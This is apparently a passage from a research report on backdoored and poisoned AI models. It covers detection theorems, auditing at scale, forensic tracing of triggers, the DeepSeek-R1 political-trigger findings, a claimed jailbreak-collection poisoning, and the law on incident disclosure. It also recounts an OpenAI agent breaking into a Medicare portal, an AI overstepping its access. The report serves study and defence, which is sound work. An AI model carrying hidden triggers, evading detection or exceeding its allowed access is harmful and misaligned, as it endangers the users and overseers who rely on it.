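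The result requires three things of the network:

- The first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves unchanged, and it reduces the size of the input.
- In the remaining layers, small changes to the input never cause very large changes to the output, and the reverse is also true.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values in a digital photograph.

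The backdoor also differs from the others in this report. Its owner knows a secret change that can be added to any input, making the input quite different while leaving the model's output almost the same. Someone could use this to get a forbidden image past a filter, but it would not make an agent download a program. Without the secret, finding two quite different inputs that produce nearly the same output is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

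Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger manipulated inputs than the key's owner can, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power. The paper also describes an earlier theorem that covers some language models, but its method is far too inefficient for practical use and requires even honest models to contain scrambled programs.

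*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) points in the other direction. It considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned examples. The attacker can install the backdoor only if training can learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many examples as the attacker can then run the same training procedure and learn the rule too.

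Kaneko tested backdoors with secret trigger rules in four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on a simple secret, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when the secret made the rule as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

This limits what poisoners can do, but defenders may still miss their backdoors. The theorem assumes that the defender already has inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which a company with no reason for suspicion does not have. The theorem also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly, so it does not cover Lazarus.

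The theorems show that no efficient test can detect every backdoor. They do less to explain why no confirmed attack has been publicly documented, because none of them shows that someone can plant an undetectable command in a modern language model whose weights are public. An attacker also does not need a backdoor that sophisticated to get past today's detectors.

### Who examines the weights of models in use

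Most of the results above come from models that researchers backdoored themselves. To find a real attack, someone has to run a detector on models from elsewhere and investigate anything it flags.

Düzgün's scan of 3.27 million repositories did not examine what the models had learned. Microsoft offers scanning for "high-visibility models" in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. That service looks for malware, so a model can pass without being checked for a neural backdoor.

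In the Lazarus experiments, the auditors also scanned 103 public checkpoints that the researchers had not edited. Astra flagged one and Opus flagged two. Zeng and colleagues counted these as false positives, which is almost certainly right, but the experiment was meant to measure the auditors' accuracy, and the researchers assumed from the start that the public checkpoints were clean. An investigation into real backdoors would have to treat each flag as a possible backdoor.

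The researchers' recommendations also suggest that screening models is not yet universal, since people rarely recommend what everyone already does. They ask platforms to scan every model they host and to display its audit status before anyone can download it. They argue that inspecting checkpoints should become routine instead of remaining a specialised investigation with custom tools. Reese and colleagues likewise recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems.

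The time auditing takes is part of the problem. Two hours of auditing for each of the 3.27 million repositories would take about 6.5 million hours. Running 1,000 audits at once would still take roughly nine months. People would upload many more models in that time, and the auditors would also flag thousands of clean ones. A platform could reduce the work by skipping duplicates and starting with the most popular models. It could also run a quick weight-based check on everything, though this would mostly find techniques the check's makers already knew.

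Outsiders can't do any of this for the models most people use through a website or app, because the developers keep the weights private. Customers can test the answers, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such tests cannot rule out a backdoor. Developers can examine the weights or give someone else access, and they may well do so without publishing the results, in which case the public couldn't tell a clean audit from no audit.

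## Tracing harm to a backdoor and proving it was deliberate

Suppose a company's coding agent runs a program that nobody asked for. A neural backdoor could be responsible, but so could a malicious web page, an altered chat template or an ordinary mistake by the model. To confirm an attack, investigators have to reproduce the output, find what triggers it and show that the weights are the cause. They then have to work out how the behaviour got into the weights, who put it there and why. Other people hold many of the records they need, and some may never have existed.

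| Question | Records that would help | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does it happen again? | The complete input, the model version and its settings | Web pages and files that the agent read |
| What triggers it? | Many runs that differ in one detail | Enough runs, and a neutral phrase for comparison |
| Are the weights responsible? | The chat template, hidden instructions and software versions | The hidden instructions of a commercial service |
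| When did it enter the weights? | Checkpoints from each stage of training | Intermediate checkpoints |
| What put it there? | The training data and a log of changes to the weights | Private or deleted data |
| Who did it, and why? | Access logs, messages and payments | Anything that links an account to a person |

### Reproducing the output and isolating the trigger

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a backdoor may work on one run and not on the next. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, one ordinary backdoor still worked in 7% of triggered tests after a customer's fine-tuning. An investigator who ran the correct input 30 times on that model would have about an 11% chance of never seeing the payload. The investigator also needs the whole input, because repeating the user's message will not activate the backdoor if the trigger was on a web page that has since changed.

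To find the trigger, the investigator changes one part of the input at a time. This is fairly simple when the payload is an unusual command, because a single appearance stands out. Insecure code is much harder because every model writes some of it, so the investigator has to compare rates. Suppose a phrase raises the share of insecure answers from 19% to 27%. To have an 80% chance of confirming the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs a little over 400 answers with the phrase and as many without it.

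Such comparisons can easily mislead. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) asked language models to write code with and without details of an industry such as banking or nuclear power. Automatic checkers flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those from industry prompts. The apparent safety benefit of industry details was small enough to be chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the nine types of flaw. The longer industry prompts also sometimes changed the task itself. When the researchers replaced only the terminology, the checkers flagged 13.2%.

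They also ran a placebo test with two industries that are not critical infrastructure, online shopping and online education. The rate was 10.5%, close to the 11.4% for the critical industries, so any small effect had little to do with nuclear reactors or banks. An investigator who suspects a particular word needs the same kind of control. Care is also needed because a trigger phrase always changes a prompt's grammar a little, and *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that the grammatical parts of a prompt, and their position in it, significantly affect how often open models write insecure code.

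### Ruling out prompts and software

Changing a model's hidden instructions can alter its behaviour overnight, even if its weights stay the same. After xAI's chatbot Grok posted offensive material in July 2025, the company blamed several lines in Grok's instructions, including one that told it to follow the tone and context of the user it was answering (explanation reproduced in Willison 2025). Someone who saw only the posts, and could not check the instructions as xAI could, might have suspected tampered weights.

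An investigator doesn't need the developer's help to test whether an open-weight model's harmful behavior comes from its weights. The investigator can load the same weights in different software, use the official chat template, remove any added instructions and disconnect the model from the internet. If the trigger still works, the weights are very probably responsible. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, an outsider can't take any of these steps and has to rely on the developer's account.

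### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary training can also produce a trigger. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field nearby and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to treat the field as a sign of a school. An army could then disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field on it, even though nobody had tampered with the model.

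To look for such weaknesses, the researchers trained a classifier on a collection of more than a million satellite images. They then asked whether its errors depended on details that should not matter, such as cloud cover or the time of day. For one type of building, let p be the error rate among n images with the detail, p′ the rate among n′ images without it, and p* the rate for both groups together. They calculated

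z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

If the detail makes no difference, z will usually lie between −2 and 2. For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with all the others gave a z of −14.3. The researchers had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, which exaggerates the score, but chance is still very unlikely to explain one this large. So the time of day was affecting the model's accuracy, even though nobody had deliberately built that effect into the model.

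In 2024, Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched for natural trojans on a much larger scale (*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*). They ran a form of trigger inversion on 54 models downloaded from trusted sources, and counted a trigger only if it was no larger than those in published backdoor attacks. They found 315 such triggers, with at least one in every model.

A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, covering 0.9% of the picture, caused a widely used image classifier from the official PyTorch website to put 93.82% of 50,000 test images in the same wrong class. Another model classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse its classification of 90% of the test reviews. An investigator who found either trigger without knowing the model's history might well conclude that someone had planted it.

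Success depended heavily on the kind of trigger. The table gives averages of the best results the researchers found for each of 20 clean models that sort small photographs into ten classes.

| Trigger | Average attack success rate without planting |
|---|---|
| Half of another picture mixed in | 99.95% |
| Faint change computed from the picture | 95.53% |
| Small patch | 88.31% |
| Colour filter | 67.99% |
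| Slight warping of the picture | 31.50% |

A patch that works 90% of the time is therefore poor evidence that someone tampered with a model of this kind. A slight warp that works every time would be better evidence, because the researchers could not find a slight warp that worked well in clean models.

Tao and colleagues traced most of these weaknesses to the training data. When they trained three models on different random selections from the same dataset, a trigger found for one worked on the others between 81% and 96% of the time. An investigator can therefore try a suspected trigger on models that other people trained on the same data. If it works on them too, it is unlikely that someone tampered with only the suspect model. But a poisoned dataset could have affected all the models, so the investigator would also have to examine the data.

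Reese and colleagues' own experiments suggest a clearer difference between natural and planted triggers. They took the traffic-sign models from one TrojAI round and searched for small patches on the sign, like the planted ones. Some searches on backdoored models rediscovered the planted trigger. No other small patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always did. The researchers concluded that planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack.

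The two results are compatible because Reese and colleagues searched for one narrow type of patch on models that already had some training against adversarial inputs, while Tao and colleagues allowed many types of trigger. A trigger's reliability can help an examiner identify it as planted if the examiner knows how similar clean models behave, but no general threshold of reliability proves that a trigger is deliberate.

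TrojAI's detectors also misjudged clean models. Across the programme's first 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models (about 7%) were each misjudged by at least half the teams. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use. The researchers did not establish whether the reviews had produced natural trojans or the detectors worked poorly on models trained on them.

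There is little evidence on natural trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues' report has a chapter on them, but its experiments use only planted triggers, so they can't show how often clean models have natural trojans. In those experiments, backdoored versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 showed unusual attention to their trigger words. The Gemma comparison used five prompts for each trigger.

The payload may be better evidence of intent in a language model than in a classifier. A classifier with ten classes has only nine possible wrong answers, so an accidental trigger can easily produce the one an attacker would want. A language model is much less likely to produce a working command containing a criminal's server address by accident. It might still have memorised the command from a published malware report, so the investigator should check whether the address was on the web before the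 model was trained.

### Finding when and how the behaviour entered the weights

If the developer kept checkpoints from each stage of training, an investigator can test the trigger on each one in order. If a behaviour first appears at one checkpoint, it must have come from the data or edits applied since the previous one. This could narrow the search from all the training data to a few thousand fine-tuning examples. An outsider usually has only the released weights, and sometimes the base model they came from.

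The next task is to find the training data responsible for the attack. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this in image and malware classifiers. The method groups training examples by their effect on the weights, discards the groups the attack doesn't need, and repeats the process to isolate the poisoned examples. In tests on six kinds of poisoning, three of them backdoors, over 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples.

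These are excellent results, but the method needs the complete training data and an example of the attack. The results also come from datasets far smaller than a language model's. If a tracing method wrongly flagged one clean document in a million, a collection of a billion documents would produce about 1,000 false leads, while the backdoor might come from only 250 documents, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

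*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) looks for a different kind of poison, which is malicious text in a database that a model consults while answering. That text is still in the database when the investigation starts, and the attack does not involve the model's weights, so the method does not solve the problem of tracing a neural backdoor.

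Even an investigator who finds the training examples that caused the harm may see nothing wrong with them. Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* describes research in which a model learned 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography. Each was harmless and could have described many people, but together they led the model to adopt Hitler's persona. The same researchers created "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both the trigger and the payload from training data that contains neither, so an investigator could not find the trigger phrase by searching that data.

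*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports another attack that strong defences barely affected. For this attack, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, contrary to what Souly and colleagues found for their backdoors. The influence may therefore be spread over thousands of examples, so that removing any one of them would change little. An investigator could perhaps identify the dataset responsible, but might struggle to identify a specific example that somebody wrote with bad intent.

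An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned training examples to find. The useful records are then the weight file's history, the signatures on each version and the logs of who could change it.

### Ownership marks and other deliberate triggers

An investigator also has to rule out hidden marks that some owners plant to recognise stolen copies of their models. In a 2018 scheme by Yossi Adi and colleagues, the owner trains an image classifier to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of pictures. The owner also makes a cryptographic commitment to the set, which keeps it secret but lets the owner prove later what it contained. If a rival's model gives the same wrong labels, the owner reveals the set as evidence of copying.

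A caught attacker could claim that a backdoor was only an ownership mark. Surviving fine-tuning is no evidence of malice, because owners want their marks to survive it too. A harmless payload, such as the owner's name, suggests an ownership mark, and a commitment made before the investigation is stronger evidence of one. But an honest owner has a reason to stay silent, because a thief who learns the trigger can try to remove the mark.

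Research models create a similar problem. Someone may download a backdoored model from a research project and upload it again without the warning label. The person who planted the backdoor had an innocent purpose, but the person who uploaded it again may have been careless or may have wanted to harm users. The weights are identical in both cases, so evidence of intent has to come from messages, payments or a pattern of other attacks.

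Identifying the attacker is difficult even when the malicious part is readable. Neither Pluto nor JFrog could name whoever was behind the fake models they found on Hugging Face. An attack can be publicly documented without naming the attacker if other evidence establishes its purpose, as the password-stealing program did for the Mir2k models. A backdoor that only makes the code a model writes slightly worse may offer no such evidence.

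### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The most serious ambiguous case involves DeepSeek-R1, a popular open-weight model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The American security company CrowdStrike describes its tests of the model in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave the model 50 coding tasks and added unrelated phrases to the instructions about who the code was for, such as "run by the Falun Gong" (a spiritual movement banned in China). CrowdStrike used 121 combinations of phrases and ran each task five times with each combination, collecting 30,250 answers from each model it tested.

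Without any such phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same study. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative increase over 19%, or about eight percentage points.

Each combination of phrases produced 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the formula Reese and colleagues used gives z ≈ 2.2. Chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so a few should appear by accident among 121 combinations. The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. CrowdStrike's overall case is stronger because the company found statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all subjects it had expected to be sensitive.

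Another language model did most of the grading. It agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. Random grading mistakes would tend to hide a difference, but the grader could have created one if it judged code that mentioned a persecuted group more harshly. Using human graders who could not see whom the code was for would rule this out.

CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without DeepSeek's app or servers, so a filter in the app cannot explain the result. It also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. These refusals also came from the weights, and Chinese rules on political content are an obvious reason why a developer might have trained them in. This does not show that the developer trained the model to write insecure code.

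The hostile explanation is that DeepSeek, or someone inside it, taught the model to sabotage certain groups. Chinese authorities would have an interest in accessing the computers of Tibetan or Uyghur organisations. A developer could plant such a backdoor more easily than any outsider, and a small increase in ordinary-looking flaws would be easy to deny.

Some of the behaviour doesn't fit sabotage well. A saboteur would want Falun Gong developers to use the model, yet it refused nearly half of their requests. In one example, the code for a Tibetan financial institution was invalid, so it would have failed before anyone could exploit it. The flaws also varied, and an attacker would have to find each program and work out its flaw. A patient intelligence agency might accept these disadvantages, but it could have designed a much better backdoor.

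An earlier round of CrowdStrike's tests also makes a political motive harder to infer. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reported in September 2025 that about 23% of ordinary answers were flawed, against more than 42% for projects linked to Islamic State. These figures are separate from November's and should not be combined with them. The model wrote its worst code for a terrorist group, so its code may get worse for anything it has learned to associate with something bad.

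CrowdStrike favours an explanation of that kind, suggesting that training to follow the Communist Party's values may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative qualities, and that this association then affected its code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on one narrow subject changes how a model behaves on others. NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did, so some political slant in training is plausible. CrowdStrike did not test whether such a slant leads to insecure code.

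Another innocent possibility is that the model learned from worse code for some places than for others. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* gives the example of less experienced programmers in Tibet, and adds that DeepSeek's most secure code was for projects in the United States. This could explain a difference between regions, but it is less convincing for Falun Gong, which is a movement rather than a place with its own programming industry.

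Outsiders could test these explanations further without access to DeepSeek's records. As controls, they could use obscure regions and small religions that have no dispute with Beijing, which CrowdStrike's published list of places and groups lacks. If code for Bhutan were as bad as code for Tibet, political sabotage would look much less likely. They could also test the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1, which the company has released. If the base model showed the same bias, the later training could not be its source. Researchers could also train a clean model on political material that contains no code and see whether its programs became less secure.

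The behaviour probably meets the requirement that the mechanism is in the weights, and many people used the model. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% in 2025. But CrowdStrike has no evidence that anyone planted the bias deliberately or maliciously, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike sells protection against foreign hackers and would have gained a lot of attention by accusing DeepSeek of sabotage, which makes its assessment somewhat more credible.

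Other accounts were less careful. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the model's performance "declined dramatically" and linked the result to the threat of cyber espionage. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the finding as *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), with an AI-written summary. Anyone counting the monitor's entries could mistake an unexplained bias for a confirmed attack. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about such behaviour "largely without evidence", according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. CrowdStrike provided evidence of the behaviour, but the cause remains unknown.

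### Jailbreak text that may have become a trigger

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) claims that DeepSeek-R1 had trained on a public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models, maintained by Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher. The evidence is that the model dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny and asked it to free itself, apparently without an internet connection. The paper calls this a real case of data poisoning.

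They offer some circumstantial support. In July 2024 Dominick Romano, who hosted online discussions about AI, predicted that poisoned text would take about six months to appear in new models, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. A popular public collection could easily end up in training data. If Pliny published the jailbreaks partly so that future models would absorb them, publishing them would be a deliberate attempt to plant a trigger, and it would have worked on a model many people used.

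However, all this was inferred from the model's behaviour, without any of DeepSeek's training records. Pliny also had an obvious interest in the conclusion. The model may have known who Pliny was from news and social media, and played along with the request. It was also easy to jailbreak. When NIST tested a later and more secure version of R1 with a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Another successful jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of a special trigger.

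An investigator could test whether Pliny's name is the trigger by replacing it with an invented one and comparing the success rates over a few hundred attempts. If the invented name worked just as well, Pliny's name would not be the trigger. If only the real name worked, the investigator would still need DeepSeek's data to separate the effect of the jailbreak collection from that of everything else written about Pliny.

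A similar case a few days earlier probably did not involve the model's weights. Pliny announced a jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max that made the model recite obscene song lyrics, and said it used the model's search tool to retrieve text "seeded into the internet months ago". The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes a security researcher, Vitaly Simonovich, who classified it as indirect prompt injection, though some observers had called it poisoned training data. Switching off the search tool would show which description was right.

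Simonovich added that the same text could become data poisoning if a model later trained on it. A person who posts one document can therefore cause a prompt injection first and a change in a model's weights later, perhaps without planning the second effect. Pliny acted in public and claimed credit, but if someone posted such a document anonymously, an investigator who traced a trigger back to it would still not know whether that person had meant to plant a backdoor or only to share jailbreaks.

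## Whether victims and developers would disclose one

Someone who proves that an attacker planted a backdoor may not disclose it publicly. That person might work for the model's developer, a company that uses the model, a research group or a government, and publishing has very different consequences for each. The law requires companies to report some incidents, but most of these duties begin only after serious harm, and most reports stay confidential.

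### What developers and their customers stand to lose

A developer that announces a backdoor may lose customers, face lawsuits and show other attackers that its training process is vulnerable. A developer that keeps quiet risks a worse scandal if the news gets out. Let D be the damage from an announcement, P the extra damage from being caught hiding the backdoor, and q the chance that the news gets out anyway. Announcing costs D, and silence costs q(D + P) on average. A developer that considered only its own losses would keep quiet if

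q < D / (D + P)

If being caught doubled the damage, P would equal D, and silence would be cheaper whenever the chance of exposure was below one half.

A developer is much less likely to disclose a backdoor in a private model than in an open-weight one. It can replace a private model's weights on its own servers overnight, and customers will see at most what looks like a routine update. Nobody outside can examine the old version. With an open-weight model, thousands of people may still be running the backdoored copy, and only a public warning will reach them. Anyone who kept the old file can also compare it with the replacement and see where the weights changed.

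A customer that has lost data or money has more reason to speak, because it can blame its supplier. But without the developer's records, it probably cannot prove that the model's weights caused the loss, and its lawyers will advise against accusing a supplier on suspicion alone. It is easier to complain privately and switch to another model. If the customer does announce the theft, it may describe what was taken without mentioning a model, because it doesn't know the cause or isn't required to give that detail. The incident would then be public, but nobody could recognise it as a backdoor attack.

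### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 73 of the EU AI Act has required companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Companies must usually report within 15 days, but the limit is 10 days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

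An incident is serious only if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. If a bank's supplier found a backdoor in a credit model before anyone had exploited it, the supplier would therefore have nothing to report under this article.

The article may also apply to very few systems so far. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amended EU AI Act's *Article 113*, which sets the dates, leaves the reporting duty in force. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so a supplier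 could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those rules apply.

Article 73 would help someone investigate a backdoor after it had caused harm. The supplier must investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that replaced the suspect weights without telling the authorities first would probably break that rule. But the article does not require anyone to publish the report.

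A separate duty applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The July amendments did not delay it, according to the National Law Review. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code.

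That code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. They must report even if they only think it reasonably likely that the model caused the breach. Their final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyse the root cause and include the inputs that led to the harmful output. For a backdoor attack, those inputs would include the trigger, so the report could contain much of the evidence needed for a confirmed case. Developers send the report to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The code requires them to publish summaries of some safety documents, but not their incident reports.

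The code is less clear about a backdoor that someone finds before it does any harm. It defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, and developers have to report near misses only when they are part of a pattern connected with an incident that did happen. If an intruder had altered the weights, the developer might have to report the intrusion as a serious breach. But the code refers to breaches that resulted from the model's involvement, and here the model was the target. A backdoor from poisoned web pages might not involve an intrusion.

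NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, could cover more backdoors that have not yet caused harm. The EU adopted it in 2022 and gave member states until October 2024 to write it into national law. It requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, banking, health and cloud computing to report significant incidents to a national authority or response team. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

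An incident can be significant under the NIS2 directive if it could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people, even if it has not yet done so. A hospital that found a working backdoor in a model it used for diagnosis might therefore have to report it. However, a dormant backdoor may not count as an incident, because the directive defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. These reports are not normally public, but authorities may inform the public if that would help prevent or contain an incident.

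### Reporting duties in the United States

California's main AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires developers of "frontier models", those trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. An unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

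Stealing passwords or inserting flaws into a bank's code would not meet that condition. Large-scale damage might qualify under another category, harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

One category of reportable incident under the law does not require harm. A developer must report a frontier model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A backdoor that made a model hide its actions from the developer could qualify. One that inserted flaws into customers' code might not, because it would deceive the customers rather than the developer. Many open-weight models are also too small for mandatory reporting,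 though the law encourages developers to report incidents involving them.

Members of the public cannot obtain the reports through California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law also bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models, but that ban does not apply to a developer that says nothing about a backdoor.

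Employees of these developers have some protection if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, but these reports are also exempt from public records requests. An engineer could therefore alert the government to a backdoor without the public hearing of it.

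US securities rules are the main exception to this confidentiality. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to publicly disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

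A backdoor in a listed developer's main product might well be material even before it harmed anyone, but one that a large bank removed from a minor internal tool probably would not be. A company with no publicly traded securities has no such duty. The filing has to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but not its technical details, so a company could refer to "unauthorised access to our development systems" without mentioning weights or a trigger.

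| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Backdoor found before any harm | Main deadline | Reports made public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Supplier, to national authorities | Not covered | 15 days | Not required |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Developer, to the AI Office | Unclear if someone broke in; otherwise probably not covered | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Not required |
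| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors, to a national authority or response team | Possibly covered | 24 hours for a first warning | Not normally |
| California's SB 53, as enacted | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Covered only if the model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk | 15 days | Exempt from public records law |
| SEC rules of 2023 | Listed company, to investors | Covered if material | 4 business days after deciding it is material | Yes |

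A company could therefore discover a backdoor, remove it and comply with the law without telling the public. It might not have to tell a regulator either. Even if several regulators had received reports of backdoors by December 2026, the public record could look the same as it does now.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

A break-in by an OpenAI model at an Australian government website shows how slowly news of an AI incident can reach the people affected. In June 2026 the model got into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it accessed both public and non-public files. No backdoor was involved, but OpenAI was in much the same position as a developer whose backdoored model had harmed an outsider.

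Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gains access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers it | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the government agency | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 |
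| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's signals intelligence service | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | The press reports the break-in | 98 |

About two-thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what its model had done. It found out only because another incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, led it to review earlier activity. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened that part of the delay.

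OpenAI then took almost four weeks to tell the agency. It has said that it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

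A backdoor is harder to trace than an agent's break-in, so a company that waits to disclose incidents until it fully understands them would probably wait much longer to disclose a backdoor. In the meantime, its lawyers could truthfully say that the company had not yet confirmed an attack.

The Australian case is still some evidence against concealment, because OpenAI did tell the agency. But its delay may not be typical. The average delay for known incidents leaves out those that companies are still hiding, so it will be too short.

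California's AI safety law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*), so developers' duties may soon expand.

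Two days before that announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) says that Bonta blames a lack of safeguards in the suit. Executives at other developers could reasonably conclude that a public incident makes a lawsuit more likely, which raises D. They might also expect a court to be harsher on a company that had hidden the incident, which raises P. The lawsuit therefore doesn't clearly favour silence or disclosure.

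### What practitioners report anonymously

Anonymous surveys can reveal incidents that companies have kept to themselves. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning about attacks on their systems. It describes its results as the first published estimate of real machine learning security incidents that the media had not covered.

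Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented an AI system or workflow where they worked. Most of their descriptions of what happened did not concern attacks on machine learning, so the figure does not show that there were many hidden attacks.

| Description | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Attack meant to fool a finished model | 3 |
| Poisoning of training | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
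| Other security incident, such as cryptocurrency mining | 4 |
| Blank or too vague to classify | 9 |

Even the five apparent attacks on machine learning are uncertain. Two of the three attempts to fool a model involved image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them intentionally. In one poisoning case, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. The respondent who reported the other poisoning case wrote only about systems "being retrained to provide false outputs", which could equally describe a backdoor or an attempt to make a model worse.

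None of the 139 respondents clearly described a backdoor. This would make a true rate above about 2% unlikely if the respondents were a random sample and each would have known about a backdoor and reported it, but neither condition holds. The researchers recruited people through personal contacts and online communities, and two in five worked for organisations that were still developing models or getting them into production. A respondent could also have had a backdoored model without knowing it. The researchers did not verify any answers, and one person declined to take part because of confidentiality.

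The survey shows that some apparent attacks on machine learning never reach the news, but companies may not be deliberately hiding them. A dispute with a few data labellers, for example, may not interest a journalist. The survey also predates the agents that have made backdoors more valuable to attackers, so it can't show how often companies have kept quiet about a backdoored agent.

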